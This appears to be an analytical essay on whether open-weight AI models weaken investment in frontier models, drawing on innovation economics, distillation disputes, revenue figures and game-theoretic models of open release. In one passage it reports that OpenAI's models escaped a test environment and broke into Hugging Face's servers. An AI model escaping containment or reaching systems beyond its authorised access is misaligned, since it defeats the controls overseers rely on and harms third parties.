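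Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, disputes both the charge of communism and the economic argument. He points out that private companies and volunteers supply open-source software without state help. Linux, a free operating system, does much of what Windows and macOS do, yet it did not end investment in software. It became the basis for Android phones and much of cloud computing, and companies earned their money from applications, data and services built on top of it. Stout also sees a contradiction in Ball's position. If customers keep paying for frontier models, free models are no great threat to them, and if customers switch, they have decided that frontier models aren't worth the extra price.

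The worked example shows that Ball could be right on both counts. After day 180, customers still value the upgrade at 2 dollars a day more than the free model and still pay for it, but the company doesn't earn back its billion dollars. What customers will pay once a free substitute exists is weak evidence of whether the original was worth creating, just as patients switching to a generic drug doesn't mean they think the research money was wasted.

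The comparison with Linux is also weaker than it looks. Thousands of programmers improved Linux in small steps, and each company that paid some of them risked little. But a developer has to pay for most of a frontier training run before anyone knows how good the result is. Lambert said in his conversation with Ball that companies have often given away one product to sell another, but none has done it with a product that costs a trillion dollars to make. He and Ball considered who else might pay, including billionaires, a consortium of large companies, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds. Ball thought a global consortium was possible but probably bad for the world, and Lambert thought it would produce worse AI.

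Stout is more persuasive when he says that value can move to other products, because a cloud company can profit from a model that earns nothing itself. That helps explain why some firms choose openness. But a company can profit this way from a model a few months behind the frontier, which is much cheaper to make, so the argument doesn't show that anyone will fund the most advanced model if it earns nothing itself.

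Stout thinks an unfair-trade complaint would be more plausible than Ball's general argument, since a state-backed company that sells below cost to damage foreign rivals may be guilty of dumping. But he doubts that this complaint would work either, because a company that gives its weights away can hardly raise the price later to recover its losses. Lambert's account is less reassuring for American labs, because he says Chinese economic planners want wide adoption first and profits later, as in cars and solar panels. Moonshot can't withdraw Kimi K3, but it could keep its next model closed, so its early losses might still pay off.

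### When close rivalry raises investment

Economists have long disagreed about whether competition encourages innovation. In 2005, Philippe Aghion and four co-authors offered a theory in which competition can encourage or discourage it, depending on how close the competitors are in technology.

Suppose a company earns 10 when it is ahead of its rival, 4 when the two are level and nothing when it is behind. Moving ahead from level then adds 6, and catching up from behind adds 4. If fiercer competition cuts the profit from being level to 1, moving ahead adds 9 and catching up adds only 1, so level companies have more reason to innovate and those behind have less. Aghion and his co-authors called the level companies' response escaping competition. When they compared the patents of British companies from the 1970s to the 1990s, they found that innovation rose with competition up to a point and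 then fell, forming an inverted U.

OpenAI and Anthropic are close enough for this theory to apply. A free model just behind them makes it less profitable for either company to stand still, and so may push each to move ahead sooner. The earlier calculation can't produce that effect because it assumes that a closed model level with an open one already earns nothing. The faster releases that Cloutier and colleagues found are what one would expect if companies were trying to escape competition, or if AI tools had made development faster.

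The theory is less encouraging for closed developers that are not in the lead. In July, Lambert ranked Kimi K3 above the best public models from Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. A company in that position has to spend heavily to offer something better than the free model. Google and Meta can pay for this with income from their other businesses, but a startup that depends on sales of its model can't. Free models might therefore increase investment by the leaders and discourage it among everyone behind them, which would leave fewer companies at the frontier.

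Closed leaders and their open followers are also unequal rivals. In the basic version of the theory, a company that falls too far behind automatically copies the leader's older technology, so the leader gains nothing by extending its lead. How far this applies to AI depends on how much it costs a follower to copy the leader's technology.

Catching up seems to be much cheaper than leading. Lambert says that Chinese labs have raised orders of magnitude less money than OpenAI and Anthropic, and suggests this is partly because they aim to catch up rather than invent the next approach. For example, once OpenAI had shown that training a model to reason at length worked, other labs could put their computing power into that method and skip most of the dead ends. They only needed to know that OpenAI's model existed, not to have access to it.

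### Distillation as a share in a rival's investment

Distillation lets a follower copy a stronger model's behavior as well as the idea behind it. The developer sends many questions to the stronger model, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models. DeepSeek, for instance, used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1, to teach smaller Qwen and Llama models to reason. When the stronger model belongs to a competitor, the follower gets part of the benefit of that company's research, data and failed experiments for the price of the queries.

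This can weaken the incentive to invest, because the closed company's own upgrade can cause the open model to improve. In the worked example, the open model reached 6 dollars whatever the closed company did. Suppose instead that its developer has already learned what it can from the current closed model, so the open model stays at 2 dollars unless there is an upgrade to copy. The closed company then earns 1,095 million dollars without the upgrade and 1,450 million with it, because the open model catches up after day 180. The upgrade adds 355 million instead of 910 million. Real distillation is rarely this effective, since closed labs often hide a model's intermediate reasoning and a rival can train only on the output it sees.

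On 22 July 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. According to Stout, Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had used a platform designed to avoid detection and had reached export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Within hours, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions. Anthropic had separately disclosed that three Chinese labs, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

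Those 16 million exchanges are evidence that large-scale copying happens. They average nearly 700 per account and are twenty times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its smaller models. But the total covers three labs and doesn't show how much of Kimi K3's ability came from Fable. Lambert thinks distillation contributed relatively little at most, because Moonshot solved many of the same engineering problems as the American labs. Moonshot attributes a roughly 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency over Kimi K2 to changes in the model's design, training and data. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, calls the model "somewhat distilled" and suspects it does better on benchmarks than in practical use. These views are compatible, since a lab can be good at engineering and also copy. But Lambert and Mowshowitz are both judging from the finished model, and the training data would be much better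 evidence.

Only the defence of distillation in Microsoft's July letter surprised Willison. Stout accepts that fraudulent access is a problem but blames weak security at the labs that sell access. He thinks they are best placed to stop it because they can see who opens an account, how the customer pays and what the queries look like. He argues that restricting open models instead would protect these labs from the consequences of their failures. According to the news site TNW (2026), Amodei concedes that enforcement is difficult because a company can often identify the accounts only after much of the distillation has happened. He wants governments to act as well.

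Neither remedy would settle the wider question about open release. A company that distils Claude and keeps the resulting model closed would still take some of Anthropic's customers, and a developer that has never queried Claude can put the same pressure on prices by publishing its weights. Open weights make the damage from distillation worse mainly because they let anyone sell the copied abilities for little more than the cost of running the model.

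### Prices, revenue and spending since 2025

Open models are cheaper than closed ones of similar quality, but the discount varies. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) cites two studies that put it at 70 to 90 percent. In March 2026, *AI Models Are the New Rebar* (Dubach, 2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-35B, at 10 cents per million input tokens, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 3 dollars. The two models matched only on selected benchmarks, so the 97 percent price difference partly reflects a difference in quality.

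The discount was much smaller near the frontier. Willison (2026) noted that most providers charged about 3 dollars per million input tokens for Kimi K3, the same price as Sonnet 4.5 in March. A model that large is expensive to run even if the weights are free. Prices per token can also mislead, because a model that uses more tokens costs more per task. Mowshowitz points out that Moonshot tested Kimi K3 at maximum effort, which typically takes far more tokens than similar tests of Fable or OpenAI's Sol.

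Some customers see open models as a way to avoid high bills. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported in June that one company had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, chief executive of the technology company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating".

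Anthropic's accounts don't show customers leaving in large numbers. Fortune (2026) put its annualized revenue at $47 billion in May. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's filing ahead of its public share sale, reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. Revenue grew by 45 percent in three months, which was slow by the company's own standards. Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth mainly to customers' disappointment with some Claude models and to a strong competitor from OpenAI. If that is right, a closed rival hurt Anthropic more than the release of Kimi K3 did in the same quarter.

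The company has also committed to roughly 800 billion dollars of computing power, about twelve times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Investors and suppliers evidently still expect frontier models to earn a great deal, but commitments this large leave little room for prices to fall. *Small Is Beautiful* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) cites estimates that AI platforms will need revenue of around 2 trillion dollars a year by 2030 to justify their planned spending. If every adult in the United States paid 20 dollars a month, the total would be only 68.5 billion dollars a year. Most of the money would have to come from businesses, and large businesses are the customers best able to run an open model themselves.

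Financial markets provide more indirect evidence. Björkegren studied 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. One possible explanation he gives is that open models lead companies to borrow more to invest, for instance in their own computing clusters. If true, this would count against Ball's argument, at least for AI spending as a whole. But Björkegren lists several other explanations, including that release dates happened to coincide with unrelated market movements, and he stresses how little data there is. Share prices of American technology firms linked to AI may have done worse around open releases, which would fit Ball's argument better, but those results are too noisy to rely on.

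Ball could be right even though investment has kept rising while open models have improved, because growing demand could account for the increase. In the worked example, suppose that the number of customers doubles to two million while the open model reaches 6 dollars after day 180. The upgrade now adds 1,820 million dollars, compared with 1,095 million with half the customers and no open competition, so the company invests more than before. Without the improvement in the open model, the upgrade would have added 2,190 million. Open release has therefore cut the return by 17 percent, and an upgrade costing 2 billion dollars is no longer worthwhile, even though spending has risen.

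Total spending on AI infrastructure is also a poor measure of spending on frontier research, because companies use the same chips to train models and to run them for customers. Open models need chips too. Scientific American reported that three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, it stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity. If free models led thousands of companies to rent hardware and run their own copies, infrastructure spending could rise even as the budget for the next frontier model fell.

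Researchers could get a better test by comparing the terms on which closed labs raised money just before and just after a sudden open release. The release of Kimi K3 surprised investors enough to be a candidate. But five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers, and the next day the White House made its accusations against Moonshot. An investor who offered the labs less money at the end of that week could have been reacting to any of these events.

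## Why established firms lose their lead, and when they keep it

The case for open release assumes that newcomers will do things that established firms put off. Economists and management researchers have proposed three reasons for the delay. An established firm may not want to replace a product that already makes money, it may misunderstand the new product, or its best customers may have no use for the new product. Any of these could hold a firm back whether or not its challenger publishes anything.

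### Profits from the old product

Suppose a company earns 60 from its old product and would earn 100 from a new one that replaces it. The company gains only 40 by introducing the new product, while an entrant with nothing to replace gains the full 100. If development costs 70, only the entrant goes ahead.

Economists call this the replacement effect. Arrow (1962) derived it in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* by comparing a monopolist with an outside inventor who licenses a cheaper production method to competing manufacturers. Suppose customers buy 100 − *p* units at price *p*, and each unit costs 60 to make. The monopolist does best by charging 80, which earns it 20 on each of 20 units, or 400. Competing manufacturers charge 60, sell 40 units and make no profit. An inventor who cuts the cost to 40 can charge them a royalty of 20 per unit, or 800 in all, since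 at any higher royalty they would go back to the old method. The same invention would raise the monopolist's profit from 400 to 900, a gain of only 500.

| Unit cost after the invention | Monopolist's gain | Outside inventor's royalties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 59 | 20 | 40 |
| 40 | 500 | 800 |
| 10 | 1,625 | 2,025 |

The outsider gains more than the monopolist in every row. The difference grows with the size of the invention until it equals the 400 that the monopolist was already earning. But the proportional difference shrinks, with the outsider gaining twice as much as the monopolist from the smallest invention and only a quarter more from the largest.

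The inventor can charge royalties only because nobody may use the invention for free. Arrow's result assumes a perfect and permanent exclusive right, as Gilbert (2006) explains in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation. A newcomer that publishes its weights has no such right, so it can't count on the 100, even though it has no old profits to lose.

Gilbert also warns that the result may not carry over from cheaper production methods to new products. A company that owns both the old and the new product can keep selling the old one to customers who won't pay for the new one, as AI developers do with small and large models. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that a monopolist can then have the stronger incentive to innovate.

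In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery gave a reason for an established firm to move first. Suppose the firm earns 60 today and would earn 100 if it introduced a new product before an entrant did. If the entrant introduced it first, competition would leave the entrant with 50 and the established firm with 20. The established firm should therefore compare the 100 with 20, not with the 60 it earns today. Introducing the product first is worth 80 to the established firm and 50 to the entrant, so the established firm will spend more to do it. It has this larger incentive whenever one company with both products would earn more than two rivals combined.

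A monopolist might even patent a technology and leave it unused. This pays if patenting costs less than the profit the monopolist would lose to an entrant, as Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017) summarise the argument. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that an efficient entrant would win if companies could sell their patents. The established firm also has less reason to hurry when nobody knows how long the research will take, because it keeps earning 60 in the meantime.

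An established firm can pre-empt an entrant only if it can shut the entrant out, and AI companies have rarely been able to do that. Google obtained an American patent on the transformer in 2019 but didn't use it to stop OpenAI. Open weights make pre-emption even harder, because when an established firm trains a better model first, newcomers can still build on a free model from someone else.

### Mistaking a new design for an old one

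An established firm may want the new product and still build it badly. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) distinguishes knowledge of a product's parts from knowledge of how the parts work together. A maker of ceiling fans already knows most of what it needs about the motor and blades of a small portable fan. But in the portable fan, the size of the motor affects the blades and housing in new ways. If the company's motor and blade groups discuss only what mattered in ceiling fans, neither may notice.

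Henderson and Clark studied photolithographic aligners, machines that position a patterned mask over a silicon wafer so light can transfer the pattern to the chip. They collected data on sales and research spending for every development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The machines' parts worked on the same basic principles throughout, yet a new company took the lead with each new generation. The shares below are of total sales up to 1986, when the last generation was still new.

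| Generation | Leader and share | Previous leader's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contact aligners | Cobilt, 44% | – |
| Proximity aligners | Canon, 67% | Cobilt, none listed |
| Scanners | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First steppers | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second steppers | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

The clearest example is Kasper Instruments, which supplied about half the market for contact aligners in 1973. Contact aligners hold the mask against the wafer, which can damage the mask. A proximity aligner leaves a small gap between them, so the mechanism that sets the gap must be far more accurate and work closely with the rest of the machine. Kasper offered a proximity mode before Canon did, but it treated the change as routine and only slightly modified its old mechanism. When customers complained of poor alignment, Kasper blamed the customers' processing errors, which had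 usually been the cause with contact aligners. Its engineers then examined Canon's machine and called it "merely a copy" of their own, overlooking the redesigned gap mechanism. Kasper left the industry in 1981. GCA later dismissed Nikon's stepper as a copy too.

In nearly every generation, the old leaders had invested heavily in the next machine, so the replacement effect can't be the whole explanation. But Henderson and Clark chose this industry partly because it offered several examples of their theory, and they acknowledge that Kasper also had manufacturing problems and frequent changes of management. In *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, Henderson (1993) returned to the same industry and argued for studying incentives and organisation together. If organisational problems are significant, testing incentives alone will give misleading results.

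### Customers who want more of the same

Christensen argued in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) that established firms lose their lead because they serve their existing customers well. In 1981, a typical new 5.25-inch disk drive stored 10 megabytes and cost 2,000 dollars, or 200 dollars per megabyte. An 8-inch drive stored 60 megabytes and cost 3,000 dollars, or 50 dollars per megabyte. Minicomputer makers, who bought the 8-inch drives, had no use for the smaller one, but it suited the makers of the first desktop computers because it was cheaper and weighed 6 pounds instead of 21. Its capacity then grew by about 50 percent a year, twice as fast as desktop users needed, until it was good enough for larger computers as well. Of the four leading makers of 8-inch drives, only Micropolis became a significant producer of 5.25-inch drives.

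Seagate, which had led the move to 5.25 inches, nearly repeated the mistake. Its engineers showed customers a working 3.5-inch drive in early 1985. Those customers made full-sized desktop computers and wanted 40 to 60 megabytes, but the prototype held only 20. Seagate's executives therefore cancelled the drive. By the time the company began shipping 3.5-inch drives in 1988, the industry had sold almost $750 million worth of them, many for portable computers.

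In the disk drive industry, established firms led every improvement that their existing customers wanted, however difficult. IBM and its rivals each spent over 100 million dollars on thin-film recording heads, which let disks store data more densely. Only four of the roughly sixty companies that entered the industry between 1982 and 1986 tried to use these heads in their first products, and all four failed commercially. Frontier AI models resemble the thin-film heads, since they are very expensive and existing customers want them. A cheap open model that is good enough for simpler work is closer to the small drive.

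Most newcomers to the disk drive industry failed, even though they had no old business to protect. By 1995, 16 of the 17 companies that were in the industry in 1976 (94 percent) had failed or sold their drive businesses, leaving only IBM. Another 129 companies entered during those years, and 109 of them (84 percent) also failed.

Christensen doubted that fear of losing existing sales had to hold established firms back, because smaller disk drives first sold in new markets. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, found that this fear mattered a great deal in the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. According to the paper's 2011 draft, Igami used yearly industry records to estimate how readily customers would swap one size for the other, what each drive cost to make and what each kind of company had to spend to launch the new one. He then simulated the industry as if established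 firms ignored the new drive's effect on their existing sales.

In the published version, the replacement effect explains at least 57 percent of the difference in innovation between established firms and entrants. The established firms lagged even though they could innovate more cheaply and had strong reasons to pre-empt their rivals. In the draft, Igami suggested that much of what researchers had taken for organisational inertia may be the replacement effect. The results are good evidence for Arrow, and they come from Christensen's favourite industry. The exact percentage depends on a model of what companies expected to earn, so it is less secure than the finding that old profits mattered.

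Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh checked whether Christensen's theory fits his other examples. For *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), they took 77 cases from two of his books and asked experts on each case about four elements of the theory. Only seven cases, or 9 percent, had all four. Established firms had not been steadily improving their products in 31 percent of cases and had not gone beyond what customers needed in 78 percent. They lacked the ability to respond in 39 percent, and the new technology did not displace them in 38 percent.

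Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) calls this a very literal reading of the theory. Requiring all four elements is strict, and 60 of the 77 cases fail just on the requirement that products exceed customers' needs. But if the elements were unrelated, we would expect four or five cases to have them all by chance. Seven did, which is only slightly more, so there is little sign that the elements tend to occur together.

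The theory also led Christensen to a wrong prediction about disk drives. He and Joseph Bower warned that companies that stuck with 2.5-inch drives would lose to makers of 1.8-inch ones. By 2015, nobody made 1.8-inch drives any more, and 2.5 inches was one of the two sizes that dominated the industry. One expert told King and Baatartogtokh that Seagate had lost its lead only temporarily, and that it and other drive makers usually responded well to such threats.

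King and Baatartogtokh suggest a much simpler explanation, that newcomers often win because there are more of them. In at least 30 percent of the cases, a new opportunity attracted a rush of companies, including established ones, and the best idea was likely to come from the larger group. This could be true of AI too. People remember OpenAI and DeepSeek, but few could name the startups that trained a language model and closed.

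### What an inventor needs besides the invention

An established firm can enter a market late and still take the profits. The British company EMI invented the CT scanner and introduced it in the United States in 1973. It lost the lead to later entrants within six years and had left the business by the eighth year. Teece uses this case in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, to explain why inventors often lose to followers.

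A new product needs manufacturing, distribution and support, which Teece calls complementary assets. If patents or secrecy protect the invention well, the inventor has time to build or buy them. If others can copy it easily, the inventor's position depends on whether the industry has settled on a standard design. Before that, companies compete mainly on design, and a newcomer has a good chance. Afterwards they compete on price and volume, and profits go to whoever already has the factories, sales staff and customers. IBM's 1981 personal computer, for example, quickly set the standard even though it contained nothing advanced.

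It also matters how easily a newcomer can get the assets it needs. A company that designs running shoes can use almost any shoe factory, but Mazda needed special repair shops for its rotary engine. In AI, a newcomer can rent computing power, but it is harder to get its product onto a billion phones or win the trust of a bank's legal department.

Mary Tripsas's 1997 study of typesetting machines from 1886 to 1990 is the best-known test of this idea. New technologies repeatedly made the established manufacturers' engineering skills obsolete, and their first machines in each new generation were often worse than the newcomers'. Several survived anyway, largely because they owned libraries of typefaces that printers wanted and newcomers couldn't quickly reproduce.

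A developer that publishes its model's weights chooses the conditions in which Teece expects inventors to do worst. Anyone can copy the model at once, including companies with far more customers. The developer may still profit if it has complementary assets, but new companies usually lack them.

### Google after the transformer

Google published the transformer design in 2017 and had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021, but did not release it to the general public. In November 2022, OpenAI, a company founded in 2015, launched ChatGPT, which uses the same basic design. Google released its own chatbot, Bard, to the public four months later, and it compared poorly with ChatGPT.

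Google had an enormous business to protect. It earned about 162 billion dollars from search and related advertising in 2022, and a chatbot that answers questions directly leaves less room for ads. Google had also treated the transformer as a better part for an existing product, which is roughly the mistake that Henderson and Clark describe. From 2019 it used a transformer called BERT to interpret search queries, while OpenAI built a new kind of product around the same technology. ChatGPT was less reliable than search and knew nothing about recent events, so someone who judged it as a search engine would have found it inferior, just as Seagate's customers found the small drive inferior.

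Google's caution about its reputation probably contributed to the delay as well. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that the company had to move more conservatively than a small startup. None of the theories covers this, although it is a disadvantage of having an older business. Because so many explanations fit the same delay, the Google case can't show which is right.

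Google's recovery is more informative. Once ChatGPT existed, Google could no longer protect its old profits by waiting, so Gilbert and Newbery's comparison applied instead of Arrow's. Google merged its two main AI laboratories in April 2023 and replaced Bard with Gemini. It already had its own AI chips and data centres, and products with billions of users. When Gemini 3 came out in November 2025, it beat OpenAI's models on many public tests, and within weeks OpenAI's chief executive told staff to put other projects aside and improve ChatGPT. Google's position has varied since, as Lambert's July ranking showed, but it is again at the frontier.

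Being slow therefore put Google behind for about three years but did not ruin it. Kasper lacked comparable resources to recover from its mistake. Google also returned to the frontier with closed models, so openness does not explain its recovery. Openness explains its rivals' initial lead only in that OpenAI could build ChatGPT because Google had published its research.

### Liang's argument about large firms

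In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng said that large firms already have customers, but that "their cash-flow businesses are also their burden" and leave them open to disruption at any time. He did not explain why these businesses are a burden. One possible reason is the replacement effect, and another is that managers neglect research that doesn't serve the existing business.

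The interview also contains evidence against Liang's view. In May 2024, DeepSeek priced its V2 model at 1 yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance soon cut the price of its flagship model to match, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. Liang believed the large firms had much higher costs than DeepSeek and were selling at a loss. If so, their older businesses were paying for the price cuts, which a company with only one product could not have kept up for long.

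DeepSeek also had a cash-generating business behind it. High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, paid for all of its work and gave it access to thousands of chips. Cheap language models don't reduce a hedge fund's trading profits, so DeepSeek's work didn't threaten the business that funded it. This suggests a narrower version of Liang's claim, in which an older business is a burden if the new technology threatens its sales and is otherwise mostly a source of money. The same large firms have since done well with open models, including Alibaba, whose Qwen is widely reused.

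Liang said that large firms are vulnerable because of their older businesses. He did not offer openness as the reason a small company could win. He said that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing its work, and called publishing "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" that earns respect and attracts talented staff. He thought secrecy gave only temporary protection, and said that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team and the know-how it had accumulated.

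### Young firms and open firms

Supporters of open release often treat young companies and open companies as the same group, but the best-known developers fall into all four combinations.

| | Known mainly for closed models | Known mainly for open weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Young firms | OpenAI, Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot |
| Established firms | Google | Alibaba, Meta from 2023 |

Meta is the hardest case for the claim that open release is a newcomer's strategy. It already had one of the largest advertising businesses when it began releasing its Llama models in 2023, and it was the main Western advocate of open weights until it turned to closed models. Arrow's reasoning explains why releasing models openly was easy for Meta. It didn't sell access to models, so a free model didn't replace anything it earned money from. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument in 2024, writing that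 selling access to AI models was not Meta's business.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the most successful new companies in the field, and both withhold the weights of their best models. No young developer of open models is known to earn anything close to what Anthropic, founded in 2021, does. This suggests that openness is not what lets newcomers win, though the comparison covers only a handful of companies, and the Chinese ones face restrictions on buying chips that OpenAI and Anthropic don't.

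OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on established firms. The interviewer in ChinaTalk remarked to Liang that Silicon Valley's AI startups end up tying themselves to major firms. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019, and Amazon and Google have each put billions of dollars into Anthropic. In Teece's terms, the newcomers obtained complementary assets from established firms in exchange for a share of the profits. Closed weights made these deals easier because they gave investors something that rivals couldn't download.

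OpenAI and Anthropic are also no longer newcomers in Christensen's sense. He classed a company as an entrant or an established firm separately for each new technology, so Seagate was an entrant with 5.25-inch drives and an established firm by the time 3.5-inch drives appeared. OpenAI was an entrant when it launched ChatGPT, but it now has subscriptions and business contracts to protect. Free access to its best model would replace some of those sales, just as a chatbot might replace some of Google's advertising. The replacement effect therefore gives both companies a reason to keep the weights of their strongest models closed.

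Other companies' open research and models make it cheaper for a newcomer to enter the field. OpenAI benefited from Google's published research without having to publish GPT-4, and a startup today can build on Qwen or Kimi and keep its own improvements private. If a newcomer releases its own work openly, it may gain users, recruits and outside improvements, but every competitor can use that work too.

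Established firms can download the same weights as startups, and they already have customers. Free access to Bell's patents helped newcomers only in industries that Bell didn't dominate, and something similar may happen here. If a bank's software supplier and a startup both build a product on Kimi K3, the supplier already has the bank's contract, data and trust. The startup's best chance is that the supplier hesitates, perhaps because the new product would reduce its licence fees or because the bank says it wants a better version of the old one. The open weights would then let the startup enter the market, and the supplier's delay would give the startup time to win customers. A closed model that both companies could rent at the same price would give the startup much the same chance.

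## Which developers release weights, and what new companies gain

A startup that builds on free weights depends on another company's decision to publish them. On a ChinaTalk panel, Li Hang recalled a rule of thumb from Harry Shum, who used to run Microsoft's AI research: the best company will not open its models, and neither will the second-best if it wants to compete with the best, but the third and fourth might.

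### Why followers open and leaders close

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models this pattern as a game. Each company's position is a single number for how advanced its AI is, and each company tries to maximise the difference between its position and its best rival's. A company that opens its model gains because outsiders fix bugs, build extensions and want to work for the company. Its rivals also gain, because they can study the model and build on it.

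Suppose three companies have capability scores of 10, 9 and 6. If the third company releases its weights, it gains 2 points and each rival gains 1. It rises to 8 while the leader rises to 11, so the gap between them shrinks from 4 points to 3. If the leader releases its weights instead, it also gains 2, but the second company gains 3 because it can learn more from the best model. Both end up at 12, so the leader loses its 1-point lead.

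In general, a company opens its model when

*g* > *B*′ − *B*

where *g* is its own gain, *B* is the best rival's position if it stays closed and *B*′ is the best rival's position if it opens. For the third company, 2 is more than 11 − 10. For the leader, 2 is less than 12 − 9.

The leader would extend its advantage by releasing its weights if the second company gained only 1 from the release, so being ahead is not in itself a reason to stay closed. The result depends on the assumption that a weak company's release does little for companies well ahead of it. Mladenovic and colleagues consider this reasonable, and it usually is, but a leader could use an idea like DeepSeek's latent attention.

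A company can also release only part of its work, such as the weights without the training data. Suppose that a full release by the third company would move the leader up by 1 and the second company up by 3, and that half a release would have half of each effect. After a full release, the third company would be at 8 and its best rival at 12, so it would still be 4 behind. After half a release, it would be at 7 and both rivals at 10.5, so it would be only 3.5 behind. This could explain why so many developers publish weights but keep their training data private.

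The companies in the game care only about their strongest rival. This is unrealistic, since Moonshot, for example, would presumably mind if DeepSeek overtook it. In the game, if a fourth company at 5 gained 4 from the third company's release, it would overtake the third. The third would still count the release as a success because it had moved closer to the leader.

Mladenovic and colleagues measure the benefit to society by adding up all the positions. By that measure, the leader in the example should release its weights, because doing so adds 2 to its own position and 3 to the second company's. But they treat each company's own research as fixed, so the game doesn't account for lost revenue, which might make the leader spend less on its next model.

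### Customers who learn one model well

Xu, Wang and colleagues add prices to the analysis in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025, revised November 2026). In their setup, a developer sells access to its AI model to a customer, such as a software company, that adapts it into a product. In the first period, the developer has no competitor. It chooses a high or low fee and decides how open to be. Openness covers weights, documentation, tools and the right to modify the model. In the second period, a rival offers another model at the low fee, and the customer picks one of the two.

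Openness makes the developer's model cheaper to adapt, so the customer uses it more. But the customer can reuse some of what the developer published, such as tools and configurations, to adapt the rival's model. The customer's experience has the opposite effect. Its staff learn where the first model fails and how to get good results from it, and in the basic version of the theory that skill is useless with any other model. The customer stays if

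*kQ* ≥ *η*

where *Q* is how much it used the model in the first period, *k* is how much it learned per unit of use, and *η* is how open the developer was. Depending on *k*, the developer does best with one of three strategies:

- **Harvest.** When customers learn little, the developer can't keep them at a reasonable cost. It opens fully to encourage use, charges the high fee while it can and lets them leave.
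- **Defend.** When customers learn somewhat more, the developer keeps the high fee but restricts openness, so that switching stays expensive.
- **Dominate.** When customers learn a lot, the developer charges the low fee so that they use the model heavily. Their experience then ties them to it, and the developer can afford to be fairly open.

The table shows this calculation for one of the paper's sets of illustrative values. The customer earns 5 per unit of use, the fee is 2.5 or 0.5, openness ranges from 0 to 1.5, and first-period use is (1 + *η*)(5 − fee)/2.

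| Learning, *k* | Best strategy | First fee | Openness | First-period use | Developer's total profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 7.9 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

Now suppose a government requires full openness. In the last row, the customer would leave in the second period even if the developer kept its fee low, so the developer has no reason to keep it low. It switches to Harvest and charges 2.5. First-period use falls from 5.4 to 3.1. Second-period use rises from 13.6 to 14.1 because the rival's model is now easier to adapt, but not enough to make up for the loss. Total welfare, meaning all the companies' profits plus the benefit to users, falls by about 3 percent. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

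In the theory, with these values, the trap occurs only when *k* is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top 4 percent of the range Xu and colleagues consider. When *k* is 0.20, the same requirement raises use by 88 percent in both periods. They also show that the trap can disappear if customers can carry some of their skill over to another model. Many can, since a programmer who has learned to check Claude's work can check Kimi's in much the same way. Nobody has measured *k*, so the theory is a reason to watch prices after an openness requirement, but it gives little reason to expect harm.

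It also assumes that the developer sets the price of running its model. Once anyone may download and host the weights, competitors can undercut a high fee, and Harvest stops working. Moonshot keeps some control over the price of running Kimi K3 because its licence requires larger hosting companies to make a separate agreement.

### Meta, OpenAI and DeepSeek

Meta released its Llama models while it was behind OpenAI, as the game predicts for a follower. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark without weights, through its own apps and an interface for developers. Meta had not taken the lead by then, and in July Lambert ranked Kimi K3 above Meta's best public model, so a change in Meta's position doesn't explain why it withheld the weights. A better explanation is that free weights for Muse Spark would compete with Meta's own service, whereas Meta had not sold access to Llama. That resembles Defend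 only if Meta's customers have built up skill with Muse that they can't use elsewhere. Meta may also have concluded that Llama was helping its rivals more than itself.

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use, and launched the closed GPT-5 two days later. A leader can therefore get some of the goodwill of an open release without releasing the model that keeps it ahead. Rivals could learn much less from gpt-oss than from GPT-5's weights. In practice, companies decide model by model whether to release weights, whereas in the game each company makes one choice for all its models.

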